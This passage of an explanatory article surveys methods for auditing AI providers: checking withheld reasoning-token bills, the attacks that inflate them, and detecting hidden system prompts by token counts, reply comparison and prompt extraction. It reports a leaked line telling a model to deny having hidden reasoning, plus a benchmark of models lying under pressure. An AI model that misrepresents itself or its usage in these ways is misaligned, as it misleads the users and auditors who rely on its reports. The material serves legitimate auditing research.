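If the auditor asks to check token C, the provider must supply C's fingerprint, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor uses these to rebuild the final hash and compares it with the one already on file. The provider can't invent a new token at this stage, because the hashes wouldn't match. For the 2,624 reasoning tokens in the ship problem, the tree would have 4,096 places at the bottom, and checking one token would require only 12 hashes from the rest of the tree.

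This stops a provider from simply reporting a higher token count, but the provider could still build the tree from padded reasoning. CoIn therefore uses two small neural networks to check relevance. One tests whether sampled tokens fit their block, and the other tests whether the block fits the final answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and looks at 10% of the tokens in each. If the checks fail, the auditor tries more blocks, and flags the provider if none of the checks succeeds.

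Sun and colleagues added several kinds of padding to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and tested whether CoIn could detect it. The better version of CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the padded samples on average, but only when there were three added tokens for every real one. When the padding came to 10% of the reasoning, it detected 40.1%.

Honest providers would also face false alarms. The network that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12% of unpadded samples, partly because real reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. The full audit gives a provider several chances to pass, but a provider that failed every time would have to show the user its original reasoning, which the system was meant to avoid.

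CoIn also needs the provider to take part in every audit by computing the embeddings, building the tree and answering the auditor's requests. An outsider can't use it on a provider that refuses.

### Predicting the hidden length from the answer

Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, tried to do without that exchange. Their system, PALACE, predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the question and its answer. If the provider's count is much higher than the prediction, PALACE marks the reply as suspicious.

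The lengths of the question and answer are not enough for this. Sun and colleagues trained small networks on those two lengths alone, and the predictions came within 25% of the true reasoning length in only 20% to 29% of cases. PALACE uses a language model that also reads the content. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how close the prediction is:

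reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted − actual| ÷ actual)

If the true length is 2,000 tokens and the model predicts 1,500, it is wrong by a quarter and the reward is 0.75. A prediction of 4,000 or more earns nothing. The researchers trained separate versions for different subjects, and a small program chooses between them for each question. These are the results with a base model of 1.5 billion parameters:

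| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Average error | Error in the total over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

Outside general reasoning, PALACE is little help for a single reply, since roughly four in ten of its predictions are off by more than a third. It is more accurate over a whole bill because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A customer who sends thousands of mathematics questions might notice a 30% overcharge, but not a 5% one.

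PALACE needs less from the provider during an audit, but it must first learn from examples of the provider's own models' output with the full reasoning included, which only the provider has. Wang and colleagues tested it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and from a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where they could see the true lengths.

Even when a reply is fully visible, outsiders can't be sure how many tokens it contains. A word such as "golfing" might be one token or two, and only the provider knows which the model generated. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a statistical test for overreported counts. An auditor sends a series of prompts, estimates how many tokens each reply should contain, and adds up the evidence that the reported counts are too high. The threshold for accusing a provider is meant to keep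 the chance of accusing an honest one to 5%.

### Why a dishonest provider could still pass

In May 2026, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, in *Token Inflation*, attacked all three audits from the position of a provider that wants to overcharge. They inflated the counts by these amounts without detection:

| Audit | What it checks | Undetected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | whether the reasoning looks relevant | 1,469% on average |
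| PALACE | whether the count is plausible for the answer | 247% on average |
| Velasco and colleagues' test | whether the counts look right over many requests | 50.85% overall |

At the CoIn rate, a provider that should charge $100 for reasoning would charge about $1,569. The PALACE figure assumes that the provider has tampered with the examples the auditor learns from. Without that tampering, the researchers raised PALACE's estimate by about 30% just by having another model reword the answers at greater length.

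All three audits rely on evidence that the provider controls. CoIn's final hash proves that the provider chose a set of tokens and did not change it afterwards, but not that the model wrote those tokens while answering. Wang and colleagues had already noted that CoIn misses repeated passages. PALACE can show only that a count is plausible. In the statistical test, a provider can offset large overcounts on some requests with small undercounts on others. The provider can also run each of the three audits privately and submit only reports that will pass.

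Hoque and colleagues tested repairs. When the CoIn auditor chose the relevance test only after the provider had committed to its reasoning, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. This makes cheating harder but still gives no direct evidence of what the model wrote.

Stronger evidence would have to come from a source the provider can't alter. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can sign a record of what it has processed, could be one such source. If it only counts tokens, it can verify the count for visible text, but a provider could still send it padded reasoning. To rule that out, the signed record would have to cover the model's whole computation. Alternatively, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or an independent party could rerun the request. The rerun would need to reproduce the same random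 choices, since the length of the reasoning varies even when the prompt does not.

Hoque and colleagues did not build any of these systems, and they consider the overhead of running them at scale an open problem. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about sealed hardware and report a slowdown of under 3%. Outsiders sometimes see reasoning that a provider meant to withhold, but they can't rely on this to check an ordinary bill.

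### What audits of real services have found

The attacks show only what a provider could do. The closest evidence about real services concerns visible text. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for providers that secretly make a model write longer replies. In their experiments on open-weight models, one hidden instruction could make the output more than 13 times as long, and the methods they tried lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.88 percentage points.

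The test sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer reply. Suppose a model normally writes 100 tokens and the request raises that to 900. If the provider has added its own instruction to write at length, the reply might start at 900 tokens and rise only to 1,000. A small increase across many questions is therefore suspicious. On four open-weight models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1% and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services.

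When Chen and colleagues applied the test to 15 real services, 7 behaved as if something was lengthening their replies. The researchers count any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one intended to improve the answers, so this doesn't prove that those providers meant to overcharge. A service might also have an unusual model or system prompt that the four test models didn't represent. The result can't be used to infer anything about withheld reasoning, because the test assumes that customers can see all the output they pay for and that the provider counts it correctly.

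Chen and colleagues also cite audits of gateways, companies that resell access to other firms' models. These audits found charges that deviated by up to 62.8%, but they did not cover the companies that make the models. None of these studies documents OpenAI, Anthropic or Google overcounting the reasoning it withheld, but the available audits could easily have missed a case.

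## How can outsiders detect instructions that a provider has not disclosed?

The test by Chen and colleagues can suggest that something is lengthening a service's replies, but it can't establish that the cause is a hidden instruction. The provider could instead have changed the model's parameters or the numbers into which its software converts the input tokens.

To find an undisclosed instruction, outsiders look for signs of added text. The best sign is a fact that the model could only have received with the request. An input token count that is higher than expected is weaker evidence, and a difference between the service's replies and those of the same model under a known prompt is weaker still. The weakest evidence is text that the model produces when someone gets it to repeat its prompt.

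### A date the model could not have learned

On 15 August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, and the model replied "2025-08-15". It also gave the right date, in French, when the request included the system prompt "speak french" (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*).

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so GPT-5 could not have learned that day's date in training. A random guess among the days of one year would be right about once in 365 tries, and anyone can rule out luck by asking again on another day. Willison's request also didn't give the model any tools, such as a clock or web search, that could supply the date. OpenAI had most likely put the date into the input.

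The French reply shows that a developer's system prompt does not replace whatever OpenAI adds. It doesn't show which takes priority, because a request for French does not conflict with a date. Willison presumed that OpenAI's text ranks higher. In *TO OPENAI*, a post on the company's forum, a developer complained that the added date is wrong for customers in other time zones, and that if an app supplies its own date, the model uses billed reasoning on the contradiction.

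The experiment proves that OpenAI added at least one piece of information, the date, but not that it added an instruction. The date may be just a line in the chat template, as it is in OpenAI's published sample for gpt-oss.

This kind of test also works only for facts that change after training or differ between users. It would miss a hidden instruction for GPT-5 to explain its steps, because that instruction contains no such fact.

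### Measuring the input with a straight line

Hidden text of any kind takes up room in the input, and the usage record may include it. To look for it, an outsider can send messages of several known lengths and see how the reported count grows. These are invented results for two services, with the messages measured on the outsider's own tokenizer:

| Tokens sent | Reported by service A | Reported by service B |
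|---|---|---|
| 100 | 187 | 137 |
| 200 | 287 | 267 |
| 400 | 487 | 527 |

The results for each service lie on a straight line:

service A: reported = 87 + 1.0 × sent

service B: reported = 7 + 1.3 × sent

The constant is the token count the service would report for an empty message. If the chat template is known to add 7 tokens, service A has 80 unexplained tokens, enough for about 60 words of hidden text, while service B has none. Service B's count for the longest message is 127 tokens too high, a larger excess than any at service A, but this excess grows with the message because service B's tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces.

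According to Anthropic, the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text. An outsider who compared token counts for only one message on an old and a new model could mistake the extra tokens for a hidden prompt.

The rest of the request has to stay the same, because tool descriptions and images add tokens too. The outsider also needs to know the size of the template. The makers of open-weight models publish their templates, but for a closed model the outsider can only estimate the size, perhaps from the company's other models. If the company adds the same hidden text to all of them, that text will look like part of the template.

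Resellers of open-weight models are the easiest to check. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared reported input token counts with their own calculations for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter. An endpoint is one company's version of one model. At 44% of them, the count did not fit the model's official template, and the researchers found that some of these endpoints were adding hidden system prompts.

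They looked more closely at nine endpoints and listed five as having a hidden prompt. The surplus was about 25 tokens for a version of Llama 3.2 and 7 for a version of Gemma 3n. For the other three it was about one token, which is too short for an instruction and could be explained by a blank system message or a stray space in the template. Even 25 tokens is only enough for one sentence of about 19 words, although one sentence can be enough to make a model write out its reasoning.

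### When a surplus is not an instruction

Some providers acknowledge that they add tokens. xAI, which makes the Grok models, tells developers that its servers "add pre-defined tokens" to help process a request, and that these count towards the input total. It doesn't describe their content in that answer, so they could be template markers, instructions or both. Anthropic once told developers that any unbilled tokens in its counts were for "system optimizations", which is no more specific.

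A complaint on Google's developer forum shows why a surplus of tokens doesn't prove that there is a hidden prompt. In *Different count tokens between Google AI and Vertex AI*, Alzbeta_Hajna describes a text that came to 500 tokens through Vertex AI and 3,170 through Google's other developer interface. Other texts also came out about 2,670 tokens higher. A hidden prompt of about 2,000 words could produce this constant surplus. But the reply on the forum reports the same count through both interfaces when using a different software kit, so the extra tokens may have come from the first kit or from the way it counted.

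The other complaint, *Gemini Live API Reports Triple Prompt Token Consumption*, concerns an interface for spoken conversations. Developers there compared the reported input with what they expected:

| Request | Expected input tokens | Reported input tokens | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short system prompt and greeting | about 15 | 369 | about 354 |
| Longer system prompt, greeting and one tool | 154 | 1,247 | 1,093 |
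| System prompt, document, greeting and one tool | 8,431 | 23,842 or 24,293, depending on the model | 15,411 or 15,862 |

A fixed hidden text would have added the same number of tokens each time, so it can't explain most of this. Google reproduced the problem but did not give a cause in the thread.

### When an instruction leaves no surplus

A provider decides what its usage record counts and can leave out its own text. OpenAI may do this with GPT-5. It tells developers that its counting tool returns "the exact count the model will receive", including formatting tokens for roles and message boundaries, but its explanation doesn't mention added instructions. A forum user reports in *O3-pro uses 2x input tokens compared to gpt5* that a 1,000-token input counted as 1,000 tokens on GPT-5.

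The hidden GPT-5 message that users extracted in August 2025 has more than 100 words, or roughly 150 tokens. If the message is genuine and the forum user measured carefully, OpenAI leaves it out of the token count. However, the user's total of 1,000 looks rounded, since the template's markers alone should have pushed it a little higher. Anyone with access to the API could repeat the test and fit a line to the results.

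A provider could steer a model without adding any tokens, for instance through context distillation, so an input count with no surplus tokens is weak evidence that the model has no hidden instructions. A constant surplus is better evidence that it has some, provided that the outsider knows the chat template and gets the same surplus with different software.

### Prompt Detective

If token counts don't help, an outsider can compare replies. In 2025, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues devised a way to do this, called Prompt Detective, so that companies could find out whether someone else was using their system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains how the method works and adapts it to detect changes in a chatbot's political or religious slant.

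The auditor sends the same questions to the suspect service and to a reference copy of the same model with a known system prompt, repeating each question several times because a model's replies vary from run to run. Another model converts each reply into an embedding (numbers that represent its meaning). The auditor averages the embeddings for each system and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

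The averages will never match perfectly, so the auditor needs to know how far apart they would be by chance. For each question, a program pools the replies from both sides, splits them randomly into two new groups and recalculates the similarity. It repeats this many times. If the two system prompts are the same, it shouldn't matter which side a reply came from, so the new groups should be about as similar as the original ones.

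Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service and the reference have a similarity of 0.96, and that only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value that low. If the prompts were identical, a result like this would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett tested this with pairs of system prompts. In some pairs, one prompt was neutral and the other gave the model a religious belief or a belief in a conspiracy theory. In the rest, the two prompts were identical. The conspiracy prompts told the model not to mention its belief, and the questions were about politics in general. A final experiment used the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4, with and without a conservative Christian slant.

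| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
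| Edited Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

In total, the method missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs. These error rates are low, especially with so few questions, which GPT-4o wrote when asked for five at a time. All 37 Grok detections involve the same edit, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

Someone who ran the test every week for a year with a 5% threshold should also expect two or three false alarms if the provider changed nothing.

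### Why the test needs a suspect

Prompt Detective compares a service with one candidate prompt, so it can't reconstruct an unknown one. If it finds a difference, it rules out only that exact candidate, because the test is very sensitive to wording. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. A service whose prompt includes "explain each step" could therefore fail to match a candidate that includes "show your working", although the two instructions mean the same thing. Finding no difference doesn't prove a match either, only that the evidence is insufficient.

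A reference copy is harder to get for closed models. To check GPT-5 for hidden instructions, an outsider would need replies from GPT-5 without them. If OpenAI adds its message to every API request, the reference replies are generated with that message too, so the comparison can't reveal it.

Kröger and Barkett partly avoid this by comparing a service with its own past. The auditor collects replies when a model comes out, then asks the same questions later and tests for a difference. This needs no candidate and can reveal that a provider has changed something, but not instructions that were there from the start. The researchers also assume that the model stays the same, so a shift could come from a new version of the model rather than a new prompt.

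### Telling added text from a different model

A hidden prompt can mislead auditors who are checking whether a reseller is serving the right model, because it can make the right model look like the wrong one. Wang's team measured this effect by running five open-weight models with and without a system message, changing nothing else, and applying several tests meant to detect a substituted model.

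Three of the tests work on text. Model Equality Testing compares the characters in two sets of replies. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks how highly the reference model ranks the tokens the service produces, so it requires the reference model's probabilities. The third, adapted from the program LLMmap, compares embeddings, much as Prompt Detective does.

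AgentProv, the team's own test, is based on which tools a model picks rather than on the text. It gives the model an everyday task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so the researchers run 20 of these tasks 50 times each and compare how often the two models choose each tool.

The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly reported as substituted:

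| Added system message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

When a test responds to an added message, that is an error for someone checking a model's identity but a detection for someone looking for hidden text. Model Equality Testing responded to the added message in 10 of 15 cases and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each of 36 models with itself. But it also responds to a single added space, so a positive result doesn't show whether the added text matters.

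Combining tests could narrow down why a service's output differs from the reference. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment, but it reacted to an added system message in only one of 15 cases. If a service's text differs from the reference but its tool choices don't, the provider has probably kept the model and changed something else, such as the system message.

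Wang and colleagues compared Model Equality Testing with AgentProv and found that pattern at four of the five endpoints with extra input tokens and at two of the four without. The latter two may have been running the model at a different numerical precision, or had a hidden prompt that their input counts left out. The researchers could not check, because resellers don't disclose their settings.

A comparison of nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API found no difference in their tool choices. This suggests that OpenRouter wasn't adding instructions that affected those choices. The comparison couldn't have detected a message added by OpenAI, because the message would reach the model by either route.

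### When a model repeats its prompt

None of these methods reveals the wording of a hidden instruction. To find the wording, people try to get the model to repeat it. But a language model can write a convincing system prompt whether or not it has one, so other evidence is needed to confirm the text.

According to Willison, it was very hard to get GPT-5 to reveal its hidden message, but another user, Tommy Hughes, got it to produce one. The text gives the date and describes the model as "an AI assistant accessed via an API". It sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 (as brief as possible) to 10 (as detailed as possible), with an instruction to follow any length preference the developer gives. It also lists the channels in which the model may write, and ends with the unexplained line "Juice: 64".

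One reason to believe the text is that different people obtained similar versions. The forum post *TO OPENAI* contains a message with the same date and opening sentences, followed by an instruction to avoid heavy formatting such as tables unless someone asks for it. A model inventing a prompt would be unlikely to produce the same words twice. However, the two posts are independent evidence only if neither person had seen the other's text, and both carry the date 15 August 2025.

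The text is also consistent with what outsiders can observe without it. Willison had already shown that the model receives the date. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, without suggesting a value, he got the answer "about 3/10". In the forum thread, another developer complained that GPT-5 would not format code properly in an app without a special system prompt. A hidden message discouraging formatting might explain this, but so could training, so the complaint adds little evidence.

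Comparing an extract with older texts can also support it. Willison searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for "desired oververbosity" and found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before, including for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The date and the list of channels also resemble those in OpenAI's published template for gpt-oss. But public text can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recite it. A match with an earlier leak is therefore most convincing when the extract also contains something the leak did not.

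*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* includes a later extract, which the user who posted it attributes to GPT-5.2. The oververbosity scale is nearly word for word the same as in the earlier extract, but new style rules tell the model to avoid emojis, flattery and stock openings such as "Great question". The last line is now "Juice: 25", which the user takes to be the amount of reasoning the model gets when a developer sets the reasoning effort to "none". If so, a hidden line would control how much the model reasons, but the only evidence for that reading is one forum post.

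Willison suspected that Hughes's text was accurate but could not confirm it, and that level of confidence still seems right. The date is certain and the verbosity setting is likely, but the exact wording and completeness of the message remain uncertain. An outsider could better judge how far to trust such text by giving the same model a system prompt of their own and checking how accurately the model repeats it.

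### What a model's answers about itself are worth

Outsiders can also ask a model directly whether it has hidden instructions. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) relays one user's attempt in July 2025 with Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's model. The model replied that it was unable to show its system prompt. When the user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, the model answered "Yes."

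That looked like an admission, and it would have contradicted xAI's stated policy of not protecting its prompts. Willison later added two other explanations. The prompt seems to contain formatting tags that the website failed to display, so the model may have been outputting the text all along. When a user asked it to write the tags differently, part of a prompt appeared. The model might also have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it. Either way, its "Yes" didn't establish the cause, and the question had already suggested an explanation for it to agree with.

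xAI described a related problem that month, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and came back with a name from a viral joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, had written on the subject. Both answers were about the model, but the model had taken them from other people's writing.

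Models without web search have to answer questions about their own features from training data, which is older than the product they are part of. Willison (2025) gives this as a reason why chatbots are so bad at explaining those features. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, avoids the problem because it is instructed to look up its documentation first.

A provider can also dictate how a model answers questions about itself. A prompt attributed to the reasoning version of GPT-5, in an online collection titled *gpt 5*, specifies the name the model should give if asked. The next line reads "You are a reasoning model with a hidden chain of thought." The chat version's prompt reportedly told that model to deny having a hidden chain of thought. Leaked copies are poor evidence for the wording of either prompt, but if such lines exist, the model's answer about hidden reasoning repeats what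 OpenAI wrote. The answer may well be true, but the model wouldn't have reached it by examining itself.

Models' statements about their own behaviour have some value as evidence. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), researchers tested whether models lie under pressure, then asked them whether their last answer was true, in wording meant to remove the pressure. The models' answers agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases where the model had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest. The researchers suggest that some errors arise because the model stays in the role its system prompt gave it.

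In that test, however, the model was judging an answer it had just written and could still read, and the researchers could check its judgement against their own records. An outsider who asks about a hidden prompt has nothing to check the answer against, and the prompt may specify how the model should reply. A model's denial is therefore almost no evidence that it has no hidden instructions. An admission is slightly stronger evidence if it includes details the outsider can test, such as the date.

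### What providers publish

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if providers published their system prompts, but the prompts Anthropic publishes cover only some of the chats in Claude's apps.

xAI keeps Grok's prompts in a public collection on GitHub, but it has not always been complete. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Kröger and Barkett would have liked to test their method on the altered prompt, but xAI never released it.

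Two months later, Grok started to repeat antisemitic tropes. In its explanation, xAI quoted a line from the system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. After these incidents, xAI changed the prompts again and published the changes, including a line that tells Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis".

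Willison asked OpenAI to document the message sent to GPT-5, and would have been much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if its contents were public. *TO OPENAI* called on OpenAI to remove the message or let developers switch it off.

Outsiders can also use a published prompt as the candidate for Prompt Detective. They could ask Claude the same questions through the API, with Anthropic's published text as the system prompt, and in the Claude app, then test whether the replies differ. If they found no difference, Anthropic probably left out nothing that affects those answers. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the app might have an unpublished instruction or might give the model tools or user details that the API request lacked. The test is also sensitive enough to detect a typing error in the prompt.

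## Is the reasoning trained in, or does a hidden instruction ask for it?

Even if an outsider found the line "explain your reasoning" in a service's hidden text, post-training might already have taught the model to explain its reasoning without that line. If the text contained no such line, the provider could still have used one earlier and then trained the model to behave as if it were there.

When two explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't show which is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem. An outsider could send the juggler question a thousand times and get steps every time. They would learn that the model consistently answers this way, but not whether training or a hidden instruction causes it.

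### How an instruction becomes a habit

Context distillation is the clearest way for this to happen. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced it using a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. With this prompt at the start of its input, a plain language model behaved more like that assistant, but the prompt took up space in every input and added computing time.

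Training the model on the prompt's text would have had a different effect. Askell's team illustrates this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its input predicts 64 next with near certainty. A model trained on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it recognizes the sequence if someone begins to count.

They therefore trained the model to imitate its own prompted behaviour. A frozen copy reads a text with the prompt in front and gives every possible next token a probability. A second copy reads the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the frozen copy's. Formally, training minimises

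L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X the text, p₀ the frozen copy and p_θ the copy in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "show your working". After the juggler question, the frozen copy gives 90% to a token that begins an explanation and 10% to a bare "4". The second copy, without the prompt, starts at 40% and 60%. The divergence for that token is

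0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.55

If training moves the second copy to 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01, and the model begins with an explanation nearly as often as it would if asked for one.

The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many but not all of the team's tests. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

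Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the idea into a general procedure:

1. Collect or generate questions of the kind the model should handle.
2. Put each question into a "teacher" template with detailed instructions, and let the model write its reasoning and answer.
3. Pass the reply through an extractor, which decides how much of it to keep.
4. Put the same question into a "student" template with few or no instructions, and train the model to produce the extracted text from it.

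If the extractor keeps the whole reply, the model learns to write out steps that nobody requested, but if it keeps only the answer, the model learns to leave the steps out. Snell and colleagues kept only the answer when they trained a small model on sums of up to eight digits. The model got 93% right with written steps, and training raised its accuracy without them from 0% to 95%.

Their distillation of task instructions was less complete. On a measure of how closely replies matched reference answers, the model scored 43.4 with the instructions and 9.0 without them. Distillation raised the score without instructions to 34.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

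### When the two explanations predict the same replies

Let f be the model before distillation and g the model after it. Let c be the instruction and x everything the outsider sends, including earlier turns of the conversation. If the provider adds c to every request, the service gives reply y with probability f(y | c, x). If the provider has distilled c and adds nothing, the probability is g(y | x). The two explanations predict the same replies exactly when

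f(y | c, x) = g(y | x) for every x the outsider sends and every possible y

Under that condition, no set of questions can separate them, however large or clever it is.

Real distillation falls short of this. Training reduces the average divergence over the inputs it uses, so the match could be close on school mathematics and poor on a request the provider never thought of. Unusual requests are therefore the best place to look for a difference. But to interpret one, an outsider would need to know how f behaves with the instruction and how g behaves without it, and a closed service offers neither for comparison.

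A distilled model may outperform the prompted model it learned from. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own replies without the prompt and trained it on how a prompted teacher rated each token. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 68.4% without a prompt, 72.2% with one, and 76.7% after distillation. The training used questions from the same collection, so practice may explain why the student outscored its teacher. Either way, an outsider can't use imperfect or unusually good performance to tell whether the reasoning was trained in or requested by a hidden instruction.

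The condition does not cover the case where the distilled model has the instruction back in its input, g(y | c, x). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Returns* that ordinary distillation does not control this case. They distilled system prompts, game hints and advice on solving mathematics problems into small open-weight models in 14 set-ups. In 8 of them, restoring the original text made the model less accurate and often overturned answers it had got right without the text.

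An outsider could therefore test for this by adding the suspected instruction to a request and checking whether the replies get worse. The addition should presumably change little if the provider already includes the instruction, but it may make the replies worse if the provider has distilled it into the model.

Even in principle, the test is unreliable, because 6 of the 14 set-ups did not show the pattern. The outsider would also have to guess the instruction's wording. A provider could also train the effect away. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for replies that changed when the instruction returned, which reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

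### What open-weight models settle

With an open-weight model, a researcher can send the question with no instructions around it and see whether the steps remain.

The researcher has to read the chat template first, because it may contain an instruction. The template published with Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning* starts with a system message instructing the model to explore questions through "a systematic thinking process" before it gives solutions. Willison noticed how much the system prompt came up in the model's output, and found the text built into the release from Ollama, whose software runs models on a user's own computer. Ollama's copy also specifies a "Thought" section followed by a "Solution" section. Someone who typed only the juggler question would have unknowingly sent these instructions too.

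Deleting the message wouldn't cleanly separate the effect of the instruction from that of training either. Microsoft tells developers always to use it, "given the nature of the training data", so the company evidently trained the model with this instruction or a similar one. If the model stopped writing out steps without it, that would show the instruction is necessary, but only training would explain why the model follows it so thoroughly.

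Templates also change between releases. Qwen2.5 had a default system prompt that named Alibaba Cloud as its maker. Qwen's documentation confirms that Qwen3 has no default system prompt, but Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* reports that the model still names its maker correctly when asked. Qwen3 therefore draws from its parameters an answer that Qwen2.5 took from its prompt. For reasoning, the newer Qwen 3.8 may have moved some control into the prompt. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a collection of replacement templates, reports that the official template uses prompt text to steer the amount of reasoning and sets it to "xhigh" by default. This claim comes from people who offer an alternative, but anyone can check it by reading the official template.

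The researcher should also run the open-weight model on their own machine, because resellers may add text of their own and the researcher can't be sure what input the model received. At one endpoint in the *AgentProv* study, Wang and colleagues found a surplus of input tokens that varied from call to call.

Ariel et al. and Lei et al. both ran open-weight models on their own machines and saw them write out steps without being asked. The two smaller Qwen3 models in Lei et al.'s study are the clearest case, because Qwen3 has no default system prompt and the researchers had asked only for an answer in a box. No text in the input asked for reasoning, so the habit must have been in the parameters, which means training is enough to produce it.

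This does not rule out a hidden instruction in a given commercial service. Even if training alone is enough to produce the reasoning, a model can also be given an instruction, and Phi-4-reasoning has both. A provider might also train a model to reason and then add a line to control how much it writes, as the verbosity setting in GPT-5's reported hidden message would do.

Open-weight developers can't change the input on other people's machines once they publish a model, so they have good reason to build the behaviour they want into the parameters or the template. A company that runs its own servers can add or remove an instruction at any time. The open-weight results make training a likely explanation for a commercial model's step-by-step reasoning, but they are poor evidence of how often commercial providers add instructions.

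### Tests on a closed service

For a closed model, the outsider has to look for differences in how the two causes behave:

| Test | If a hidden instruction causes the steps | If training causes them | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model not to show working | It stops, unless the hidden text takes priority | It stops, unless the habit is too strong | The request may only move the steps into a separate channel |
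| Compare the API with the consumer app | Steps may appear in only one | Steps appear in both | A different model, reasoning level or set of tools; the same hidden text in both |
| Watch for sudden changes under one model name | Steps can start or stop overnight | Steps stay until the provider changes the model | A new version, lower numerical precision, a new default setting |
| Look for extra input tokens | A constant surplus | No surplus | Hidden text about something else; unknown template markers; a count that omits the provider's text |

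Telling the model not to reason is the least useful test, though it seems the most direct, because the model could stop or continue under either explanation. Qwen3-4B kept reasoning in nearly all its open-ended replies when told not to, with no hidden instruction to obey, so continued reasoning isn't a sign of one. A model that stops may still have been following a hidden instruction, because such an instruction can give way to the developer's. GPT-5's reported hidden message, for example, lets the developer's instructions on length override its own.

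If Claude writes the same steps through the API, where the app's published prompt doesn't apply, the steps don't depend on that prompt. If they appear only in the app, something in the app is responsible, but it need not be an instruction about reasoning. Even a general safety message can change a model's output detectably. When Wang and colleagues put one in front of six open-weight models, one text-comparison test flagged four of them as different from the originals, and another flagged all six.

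A quick, reversible change in behaviour is good evidence of an edited prompt, because a provider can edit a prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok in 2025, while retraining takes longer. But a provider may also prepare a new version for weeks and then switch all its customers to it at once, so a sudden change doesn't rule out retraining. The statistical test that Kröger and Barkett used can establish that replies have changed, but not whether the provider edited the prompt or switched to a new version.

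Providers sometimes store a model's parameters in fewer bits to save on hardware, which can have the same effect. In the *AgentProv* experiments, the text tests found no difference in two models stored at 8 bits per parameter but flagged both at 4 bits. Resellers may even replace the model. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of resold models that found GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, sold as GPT-5.

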